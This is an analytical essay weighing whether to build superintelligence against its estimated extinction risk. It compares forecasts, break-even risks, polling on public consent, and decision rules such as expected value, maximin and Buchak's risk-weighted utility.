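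These errors affect estimates of risk. Someone who gave the panel's rapid scenario a 20% chance and its slow one an 80% chance, ignoring anything in between, would put the probability of the AI catastrophe by 2100 at 0.2 × 10% + 0.8 × 2%, or 3.6%. Reversing the two weights raises it to 8.4%. Superforecasters' low estimates therefore deserve less trust to the extent that those estimates assumed slow progress.

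But Todd's results don't show that people have underestimated how dangerous a superintelligence would be once it existed. An AI that proves theorems sooner than expected might be easier or harder to control than expected. It might also cure diseases sooner, which would make success more valuable and raise the break-even risk. Epoch AI examined one group's forecasts for 2025. Three-quarters of the group gave more than a 10% chance to extremely bad outcomes from human-level AI, and the group's median forecasts on tests related to AI research were mostly accurate. So pessimists can forecast near-term progress well, but we can't infer from a year of test scores whether they are right about extinction.

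Researchers' survey answers suggest that they connect the timing of advanced AI only loosely with the risk of extinction. Grace and colleagues found that between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, the date by which researchers gave AI an even chance of outperforming humans at every task moved 13 years earlier, while their median estimates of extinction risk did not change.

### How much precision the decision needs

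How much this uncertainty matters depends on the break-even risk. That risk was roughly 3% in Jones's models when AI brought only wealth, roughly 30% when it also lengthened lives, and 97% with Bostrom's life expectancies. The table compares these figures with three possible risks of extinction. The numbers in brackets are the expected values of building superintelligence, where never building it has a value of 1.

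| Risk of extinction | Break-even risk 3% | Break-even risk 30% | Break-even risk 97% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | Build (1.02) | Build (1.41) | Build (33) |
| 10% | Don't build (0.93) | Build (1.29) | Build (30) |
| 50% | Don't build (0.52) | Don't build (0.71) | Build (17) |

If the break-even risk is 3%, building is the better choice at a 1% risk and forgoing is better at 10%, but no survey can reliably tell those two risks apart. Building is better at the superforecasters' estimate of 0.38%, forgoing is better at the researchers' 5%, and the tournament experts' 3% is exactly the break-even risk. The choice could also depend on how the risk is defined. If half of the researchers' 5% stands for a loss of control that would leave people living as well as they would after a success, the relevant risk is 2.5% and building is slightly better.

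If the break-even risk is 30%, building superintelligence is better than never building it at a 10% risk of extinction, but worse at 50%. Building is also better at all the median estimates from researchers and forecasters, but worse at Irving's estimate. Because the estimates fall on both sides of 30%, better evidence could make some difference to the choice. If the break-even risk is 97%, building is better at all three risks, and of the estimates above, only Yampolskiy's is clearly high enough to reverse that choice.

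The argument so far assumes a choice between building superintelligence now and never building it. If people can also wait, the size of the risk matters even to someone whose break-even risk is 97%. If the risk is 50%, a delay that halves it is worth giving up about a third of the value of success. If the risk is 1%, such a delay is worth giving up only 0.5%.

### When an average is enough

A person who is unsure of the risk can still make a now-or-never choice by using the probability-weighted average of the possible risks. Suppose someone thinks the risk is equally likely to be 10% or 30%. Building then has an expected value of 0.5 × 0.9 × V₁ + 0.5 × 0.7 × V₁ = 0.8 × V₁, the same as if the risk were known to be 20%. The spread makes no difference because the expected value falls by the same amount for every extra percentage point of risk.

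The choice between median and mean can change the decision. For the first version of the 2023 question, the median answer was 5% but the mean was 16.2%, because a minority gave very high figures. Someone whose break-even risk is 10% would build superintelligence if they used the median but not if they used the mean. If every respondent is equally likely to be right, the mean is the correct figure for expected value. The median is a better guide only if the high answers are more likely than the others to be mistakes.

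The spread matters when waiting can bring information. In every row of the next table, the break-even risk is 30%, never building is worth 1, and the average risk is 20%. The last column gives the largest share of every outcome's value that would be worth giving up for a delay that revealed the true risk.

| What someone believes about the risk | Expected value of deciding now | Expected value of learning the risk first | Largest loss worth accepting |
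|---|---|---|---|
| Certainly 20% | 1.14 | 1.14 | None |
| Equally likely to be 10% or 30% | 1.14 | 1.14 | None |
| Equally likely to be 5% or 35% | 1.14 | 1.18 | 3% |
| 80% likely to be 2.5%, 20% likely to be 90% | 1.14 | 1.31 | 13% |

Information is valuable only if it might change what people do. In the second row, forgoing superintelligence would not be better than building it whatever the true risk turned out to be, so there is no reason to wait for the answer. In the last row, people would build if the risk turned out to be 2.5% and refuse if it turned out to be 90%, so learning the answer first would avoid most of the danger. Current disagreements look more like the last row, with many researchers giving low figures and a minority giving very high ones.

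Real tests would be less informative. Suppose a test flags 80% of systems with a 90% risk but also 20% of those with a 2.5% risk. In the last row, following the test would give an expected value of 1.22 instead of 1.31, and the largest loss worth accepting would fall from 13% to about 6%.

The value of learning the true risk also depends on the break-even risk. Someone with the beliefs in the last row and a break-even risk of 97% would build at either risk, so learning which was true would not change a now-or-never choice, though it could change how long they wait. With a break-even risk of 3%, the same person would not build without further information. Learning that the risk was 2.5% would change that decision, but would raise the overall expected value by only about 0.4%, because success would be worth only slightly more than forgoing superintelligence.

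Time alone may not settle the disagreement about extinction risk. AI improved greatly between the 2016 and 2023 surveys of researchers, but the median estimate of the probability of an extremely bad outcome was 5% in both. A pause meant to resolve the disagreement would therefore need experiments for which optimists and pessimists predict different results, and both sides would have to say beforehand which results would change their minds.

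## Whether expected value is the right test

Averaging the possible risks makes sense only if people should choose whatever has the highest expected value. Critics doubt that they should when the gamble could kill everyone. Some object that nobody asked the people at risk whether they accept the gamble. Others think that adding up years of life leaves out things people care about, that tiny chances of enormous value can distort the sum, or that the worst outcome deserves extra weight.

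### Consent

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines riding in a taxi with his two closest relatives when the driver offers to jump a rising drawbridge. The jump would save five minutes and carry a 1% risk of killing everyone in the car. Any sane passenger would refuse. Häggström thinks AI companies have even more reason for restraint, because they are risking eight billion lives, nobody knows the odds, and, unlike the driver, they haven't asked the people they are putting at risk.

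Five minutes is a trivial benefit, so the example exaggerates how bad the gamble on superintelligence is. But the point about asking does not depend on the size of the benefit. A passenger may refuse even a gamble with excellent odds, and the driver would then be wrong to jump.

It is hard to say what asking eight billion people for consent would involve. A patient can refuse an operation, but if everyone on Earth had a veto, nobody could carry out any project that affects many people, including the projects that made the world rich. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson thinks anything less than a veto is not informed consent, because individuals cannot opt out. Häggström therefore asks for collective consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue that voters understand. In *full speed ahead*, his 2026 criticism of Bostrom, he wants at least "a solid majority of the world's population"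 to agree and objects that Bostrom never mentions consent.

No country has held such a vote, but pollsters have asked Americans about superintelligence. In the best-known survey, 64% opposed building it, at least for now. The communications firm Bryson Gillette surveyed 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute in autumn 2025. According to its report, *Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), the pollsters described "superhuman AI" as systems that greatly exceed the best human performance on virtually all cognitive tasks, and told respondents that supporters expect enormous benefits and critics warn of extreme risks.

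The 64% combines two different answers. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that 30% thought nobody should ever develop superhuman AI, while 34% would allow it once someone had confirmed that people could control it and make it safe. So only the 30% favored permanent relinquishment, and the rest favored a pause. Future of Life Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that, on a separate question, 64% also supported an immediate pause on advanced AI until developers prove it safe. Only 5% wanted companies to develop it as quickly as possible.

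Among respondents, 58% said that ending disease, aging and death was a good reason to build superhuman AI, and 66% said that possible human extinction was a good reason not to. So at least 24% accepted both reasons, but the survey had no question about how they would weigh one against the other. Bryson Gillette classed 16% as supporting development under current conditions and another 16% as ambiguous. Even if both groups voted to build, a majority would also need the votes of more than half of the 34% who want safety confirmed first.

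Newer polls use different questions, so they cannot show whether opposition is growing. In *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*, Mousicos (2026) reports a September 2026 survey of 1,000 registered voters by the same firm, in which 58% opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61% thought people would keep little or no control over it. Common Dreams' *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause* (2026) reports support for a bill in Congress that would also ban superintelligence.

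Polls about AI in general find more support for slowing down than for stopping. In Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 47% wanted companies to slow down development of powerful systems, and 30% wanted them to stop until someone could evaluate the systems' safety. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* reported a similar result that month. Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026) reports opinion about the pace of AI, not directly about superintelligence.

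These results make it hard to claim that Americans have consented to the present race. They are weaker evidence about whether people would take the gamble, because Americans are about 4% of the world's population and none of these polls asked what risk of extinction people would accept for a much longer life. Häggström expects most people to find such a trade absurd, even at a 1% risk. But one reader of his essay replied that he would accept 1% and seriously consider 20%.

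The best reply to the consent objection is that people have not consented to forgoing superintelligence either. Bostrom describes the choice as one between "different risky trajectories", and on the one without superintelligence, 170,000 people die every day, or about 62 million a year. Many of them are old or sick, and a healthy majority could outvote them. If a successful superintelligence would have saved them, the people who impose a ban are also deciding whether they live.

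Whether the two cases are alike depends on the difference between harming people and failing to save them. In the discussion of Bostrom's paper, one commenter argued that we blame a factory whose pollution gives people cancer, but not a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure. Another answered that a ban is more like holding a gun to a surgeon's head during an operation. A ban does use force, so comparing it to the scientist's retirement is too favorable. But the surgeon endangers only a patient who has agreed to the operation. If the operation might also kill everyone outside the hospital, stopping it would be much easier to defend, though the patient would still lose a chance to live.

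In reply to a similar complaint, Bostrom also said that analyzing a choice does not settle who should make it. A patient deciding about surgery still needs to know the odds. This is a good defense of the calculation, since informed consent is impossible without something like it, but it does not give a company the right to act on the result alone.

### What people want besides more years

An expected-value calculation requires a measure of value. Bostrom uses the length and quality of people's own lives, which leaves out their wish for humanity to continue after them. Häggström shares that wish and thinks most people would reject Bostrom's measure. He considers it paternalistic to answer that people misjudge their own interests and would be grateful for the extra centuries, and he is not prepared to accept such paternalism when it comes with a large chance of killing everyone.

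It is unclear how strongly people care about humanity's future. Critics of Bostrom's paper pointed out that governments plan to contain nuclear waste for hundreds of years. Bostrom replied that governments spend far more on present citizens and often leave large debts to later generations. Others cited falling birth rates as evidence that people care little, though people can have few children and still want humanity to survive.

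Surveys suggest that how bad people think extinction would be depends on the future they imagine it would prevent. In *The Psychology of Existential Risk* (2019), Stefan Schubert, Lucius Caviola and Nadira Faber asked people to compare no catastrophe, a catastrophe that kills 80% of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Only about a quarter thought the step from 80% to everyone was worse than the step from nobody to 80%. When the researchers told people to assume that survivors would build an extremely good future, the share rose to about three-quarters.

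A life-year count probably leaves out some preferences that matter, but nobody knows how much weight to give them. Even a small weight matters, since the optimal delay grew by years when a commenter reran Bostrom's model with one. This is a problem with his measure of value more than with expected value, because one could add the missing preferences to the calculation.

### A 97% risk for everyone, or certain death for 97%

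Another objection is compatible with the life-year measure but concerns risks that people face together. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the probability of catastrophe to stand for the expected fraction of people who die. A commenter noticed that his simplest model then cannot distinguish between two very different plans, one with a 97% chance of killing everyone and one that is certain to kill 97% of people, chosen at random, and give the rest 1,400 years.

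| | 97% risk that everyone dies | Certain death for 97% |
|---|---|---|
| Expected deaths | 7.76 billion | 7.76 billion |
| Average years of life per person | 42 | 42 |
| Survivors | Everyone or nobody | 240 million |
| Chance that humanity ends | 97% | Close to zero, if the survivors can rebuild |

Both plans give an average of 42 years, slightly more than the 40 years people have now, so either one scores higher in the model than never building superintelligence.

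The commenter thought nearly everyone would find the second plan, the certain killing, monstrous. He argued that anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should consider the first plan, the shared gamble, even worse, because it would probably leave no future generations. He concluded that the gamble must be unacceptable too. He applied the same reasoning to Bostrom's later models. Under those models, with a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 5% a year, people should launch when the risk is 32%, which he equated with killing about 2.6 billion people to lengthen the lives of the rest.

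Not everyone would rank the plans in that order. Someone who cares about equality might prefer the shared gamble, since everybody meets the same fate. So might someone who thinks killing people deliberately is worse than exposing them to a risk. People who want humanity to survive, or who especially dislike outcomes with no survivors, would prefer the plan with certain deaths. The commenter's argument works for them only if they also find that plan unacceptable, for reasons that apply to the gamble too.

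Bostrom replied that a lottery in which somebody kills people may differ morally from letting technology progress, even if the expected results are the same. He added that some egalitarians would reject the lottery because it would give people equal chances but radically unequal lives.

His first point is convincing for a government deciding whether to prohibit superintelligence, since a government that does nothing only allows a risk. It is less helpful to a company that launches the system, because the company creates the risk itself. Both points also rely on moral considerations that the life-year count leaves out. If those considerations can rule out the lottery, they may also count against the launch, so a high average life expectancy is not enough to justify either.

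### Tiny chances of enormous value

Expected value also gives strange results when probabilities are very small. Häggström calculates that a one-in-a-million chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, a terrible toll for one product. But he does not treat this as decisive, because philosophers still disagree about whether to multiply tiny probabilities by vast stakes.

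Bostrom illustrated the difficulty in *Pascal's Mugging* (2009). A mugger who has forgotten his weapon asks the philosopher Blaise Pascal to hand over his wallet, and promises to repay him by magic with an enormous number of extra happy days. Suppose the mugger promises a thousand quadrillion days and Pascal thinks the promise has a one-in-ten-quadrillion chance of being true. The expected gain is 100 happy days, which is worth more than the wallet. If Pascal were more skeptical, the mugger could promise more.

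In philosophy, fanaticism is the view that any guaranteed benefit, however large, is worse than a tiny chance of a large enough one. Ranking options by expected value leads to fanaticism whenever value has no upper limit.

Hayden Wilkinson (2022) accepts this result in *In Defense of Fanaticism*. Suppose a slightly lower chance of a vastly greater benefit is always an improvement. A long series of such improvements leads from a certain benefit to a minute chance of an astronomical one, so the last option must be better than the first. To avoid this conclusion, one must hold that at some point a tiny drop in probability outweighs any increase in value. Wilkinson adds that for people who reject fanaticism, the choice between two gambles may depend on irrelevant facts, such as how well people lived in the ancient Indus Valley, which neither gamble can affect.

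Nick Beckstead and Teruji Thomas (2024) show in *A Paradox for Tiny Probabilities and Enormous Values* that every alternative is unattractive too. They imagine a dying person with a ticket for one more year of happy life, who can repeatedly exchange it for a ticket that offers far more years but a slightly lower chance of receiving them. Suppose each exchange multiplies the years by ten and the chance by 0.999. Each exchange looks excellent on its own, but after 10,000 of them the chance of receiving any extra life is about one in 22,000.

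Continuing to exchange tickets is reckless, but stopping is timid because it means refusing a limitless gain to avoid a minute increase in risk. The only alternative is to say that each ticket is better than the one before but the last is not better than the first, which makes it impossible to rank the tickets consistently.

Jones's model with bounded utility is timid in this sense. If a year of life can never be worth more than 7 and is already worth 6.99 because people are so rich, they should refuse infinite wealth at any extinction risk above about 0.14%. Many people would find this sensible, which suggests that timidity is easier to accept for money than for years of life.

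Fanaticism can support almost any sacrifice for safety. Bostrom has written that reducing existential risk by "one millionth of one percentage point" is worth at least 100 million lives. If there could be 10¹⁶ future lives, the expected number saved is 10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸, or 100 million. With his larger figure of 10³² lives, a safety project with a 10⁻²⁰ chance of preventing extinction would save an expected trillion lives, more than any ordinary charity could.

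But expected-value reasoning can equally support speed. Suppose somebody claims that only a superintelligence launched this year could find a source of energy that supports 10²⁰ times as many lives as we thought possible. If the claim has a one-in-a-quadrillion chance of being true, launching now has a higher expected value than waiting, even at a 99% risk of extinction. Another person could invent an equally unlikely scenario in which superintelligence creates suffering on the same scale, and conclude that nobody should ever build it, so the decision would depend on who had imagined the highest stakes.

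Defenders of expected value can reply that the main arguments about superintelligence do not depend on tiny probabilities. Most of the risk estimates are 1% or higher, and the size of the future cancels out when *Astronomical Waste* compares delay with extinction. Häggström now considers the appeal to distant generations an "impractical detour", because the danger to people alive today is reason enough to act. The case for a pause that lowered the risk from 20% to 10% would not rely on fanaticism.

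The reply works less well for small changes in risk. The claim that a one-year delay is worthwhile if it cuts the risk by one in a billion depends on a tiny probability, as do many arguments for small donations to safety research. Ignoring chances below some cutoff would let people accept a large risk by dividing it into pieces that are each too small to count. If 100,000 experiments each carried a one-in-two-million risk of extinction, a person who ignored anything below one in a million would accept them all, for a total risk of nearly 5%.

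### Rules that focus on the worst outcome

Precautionary rules require avoiding catastrophe even when the odds appear to favor taking the risk. One simple version sets a fixed limit on acceptable risk. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson calls the highest extinction risk a person would accept from AI their "Faust parameter", and puts his own at 2%, partly because AI might save humanity from other dangers. Häggström warns against applying such a limit to each new model separately. If every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases.

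He also wants developers to prove that the risk is small before they launch a system. This is reasonable when nobody can estimate the risk well, but it makes not launching the default, however many people die in the meantime.

The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has developed a more detailed rule. He has long criticized strong versions of the precautionary principle because regulation can create dangers as well as prevent them. In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle* (2007), he argues that governments should take unlikely catastrophes seriously and pay for a margin of safety beyond what expected value recommends, much as people buy insurance. The size of the margin should depend on its cost and the new risks it creates.

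When nobody can assign probabilities, Sunstein is willing to consider maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. John Rawls argued in *A Theory of Justice* (1971) that this makes sense when people have no reliable probabilities, care little about gains above what the cautious option guarantees, and could hardly accept some of the outcomes the other options might bring. Stephen Gardiner adds in *A Core Precautionary Principle* (2006) that the feared outcomes must be realistic, which excludes Pascal's mugger.

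The choice about superintelligence meets some of these conditions. Extinction is unacceptable, and the estimates of its probability are poor, though ignoring them would be extreme. Rawls's condition that people care little about further gains is the most doubtful. A healthy person content with an ordinary lifespan may care little about living to 1,400, but a dying person cares a great deal about a cure. A pause meets this condition more easily than permanent relinquishment does, because it only postpones the gains.

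Maximin itself does not favor a pause, however. It considers only the worst thing each option could lead to:

| Option | Worst outcome if only AI threatens humanity | Worst outcome if war or disease does too |
|---|---|---|
| Build now | Extinction | Extinction |
| Build later | Extinction | Extinction |
| Never build | Ordinary lives continue | Extinction |

If AI is the only extinction threat, maximin recommends never building superintelligence, even if research reduced the risk to one in a trillion. If humanity could also destroy itself without superintelligence, every option has the same worst outcome, so maximin gives no reason to prefer one over another. A rule that forbids any risk of extinction wouldn't help in that case either, because every option would violate it.

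To break the tie, people have to compare how likely extinction is on each path. They can then choose the path that gives humanity the best chance of survival without deciding how good success would be, but this requires the probabilities that maximin was supposed to make unnecessary. Someone could avoid the tie by arguing that war and disease would almost certainly leave survivors, whereas a superintelligence would not. That is a serious argument, but it also depends on probabilities.

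### Giving bad outcomes extra weight

The philosopher Lara Buchak offers a compromise between maximin and expected value in *Risk and Rationality* (2013). On her theory, a person starts with the value of the worst outcome and adds the possible improvement, multiplied by a weight that depends on its probability. A cautious person uses a weight lower than the probability. If the weight is the square of the probability, for example, a 50% chance of improvement counts as only 25%.

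This kind of caution differs from the risk-aversion coefficient, which makes extra years less valuable. Buchak's cautious person may value every year equally and still refuse a coin flip between doubling their remaining life and dying at once. She argues that such caution is rational, though not required. A common defense of expected value is that it gives the best results over many gambles, but this defense is weak when losing the first gamble would prevent any others. Defenders of expected value also offer consistency arguments that apply to single choices, and they object that Buchak's theory can lead people to make plans they later want to abandon.

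If catastrophe is worth zero and people square the probability of success, building superintelligence beats never building it when

(1 − p)² × V₁ > V₀, or equivalently p < 1 − √(V₀/V₁).

When Bostrom's 1,400 years are compared with 40, the square root of 40/1,400 is about 0.17, so the break-even risk falls from 97% to 83%. If success would bring only 60 years, the square root of 40/60 is about 0.82, and the break-even risk falls from 33% to 18%. The last column of the table is for a more cautious person, who cubes the probability.

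| What success offers | Break-even risk by expected value | Probability of success squared | Probability of success cubed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years worth 7 instead of 6.5 (infinite wealth instead of ordinary growth in Jones's model, with gamma at 2) | 7.1% | 3.6% | 2.4% |
| 60 years instead of 40 | 33% | 18% | 13% |
| 80 years instead of 40 | 50% | 29% | 21% |
| 1,400 years instead of 40 | 97% | 83% | 69% |

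Someone who puts the risk at 25% and expects success to add 20 years should build superintelligence according to expected value, but not if they square the probability of success to be cautious. This caution matters much less to someone who expects 1,400 years, because it would rule out building only if the risk were at least 83%, and few estimates are that high.

It also matters less if the alternative is dangerous. If never building superintelligence carries a 20% risk of immediate extinction from something else, squaring reduces the value of that option too. The break-even risk in the 60-year example then rises from 18% to 35%.

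Risk weighting can leave the best time to launch unchanged. With a 50% starting risk and safety progress of 10% a year, the best wait in Bostrom's original model is 9.4 years. It is still 9.4 years if each person squares their own chance of living to any given age. Squaring penalizes both ways of missing the centuries after a successful launch, which are dying before it and dying in a failed launch.

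But if a government applies the same weighting to the total number of years that everyone lives, the best wait grows to about 15 years, and the risk at which it should launch falls from 19% to 10%. This is because deaths during the wait are spread across eight billion people, so their total is nearly certain, while a failed launch kills everyone at once. Such a government would also greatly prefer the certain death of 97% of people to a 97% chance that everyone dies, though each person's chance of dying is the same in both cases.

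Being cautious about the worst outcome does not always favor preventing extinction. Richard Pettigrew (2024) observes in *Should Longtermists Recommend Hastening Extinction Rather Than Delaying It?* that a long future might contain more misery than happiness. For someone who gives that possibility enough extra weight, extinction is no longer the worst outcome, and risk weighting may even favor it. Buchak's theory therefore supports protecting humanity only if people think a terrible future is too unlikely, or not terrible enough, to outweigh the good ones.
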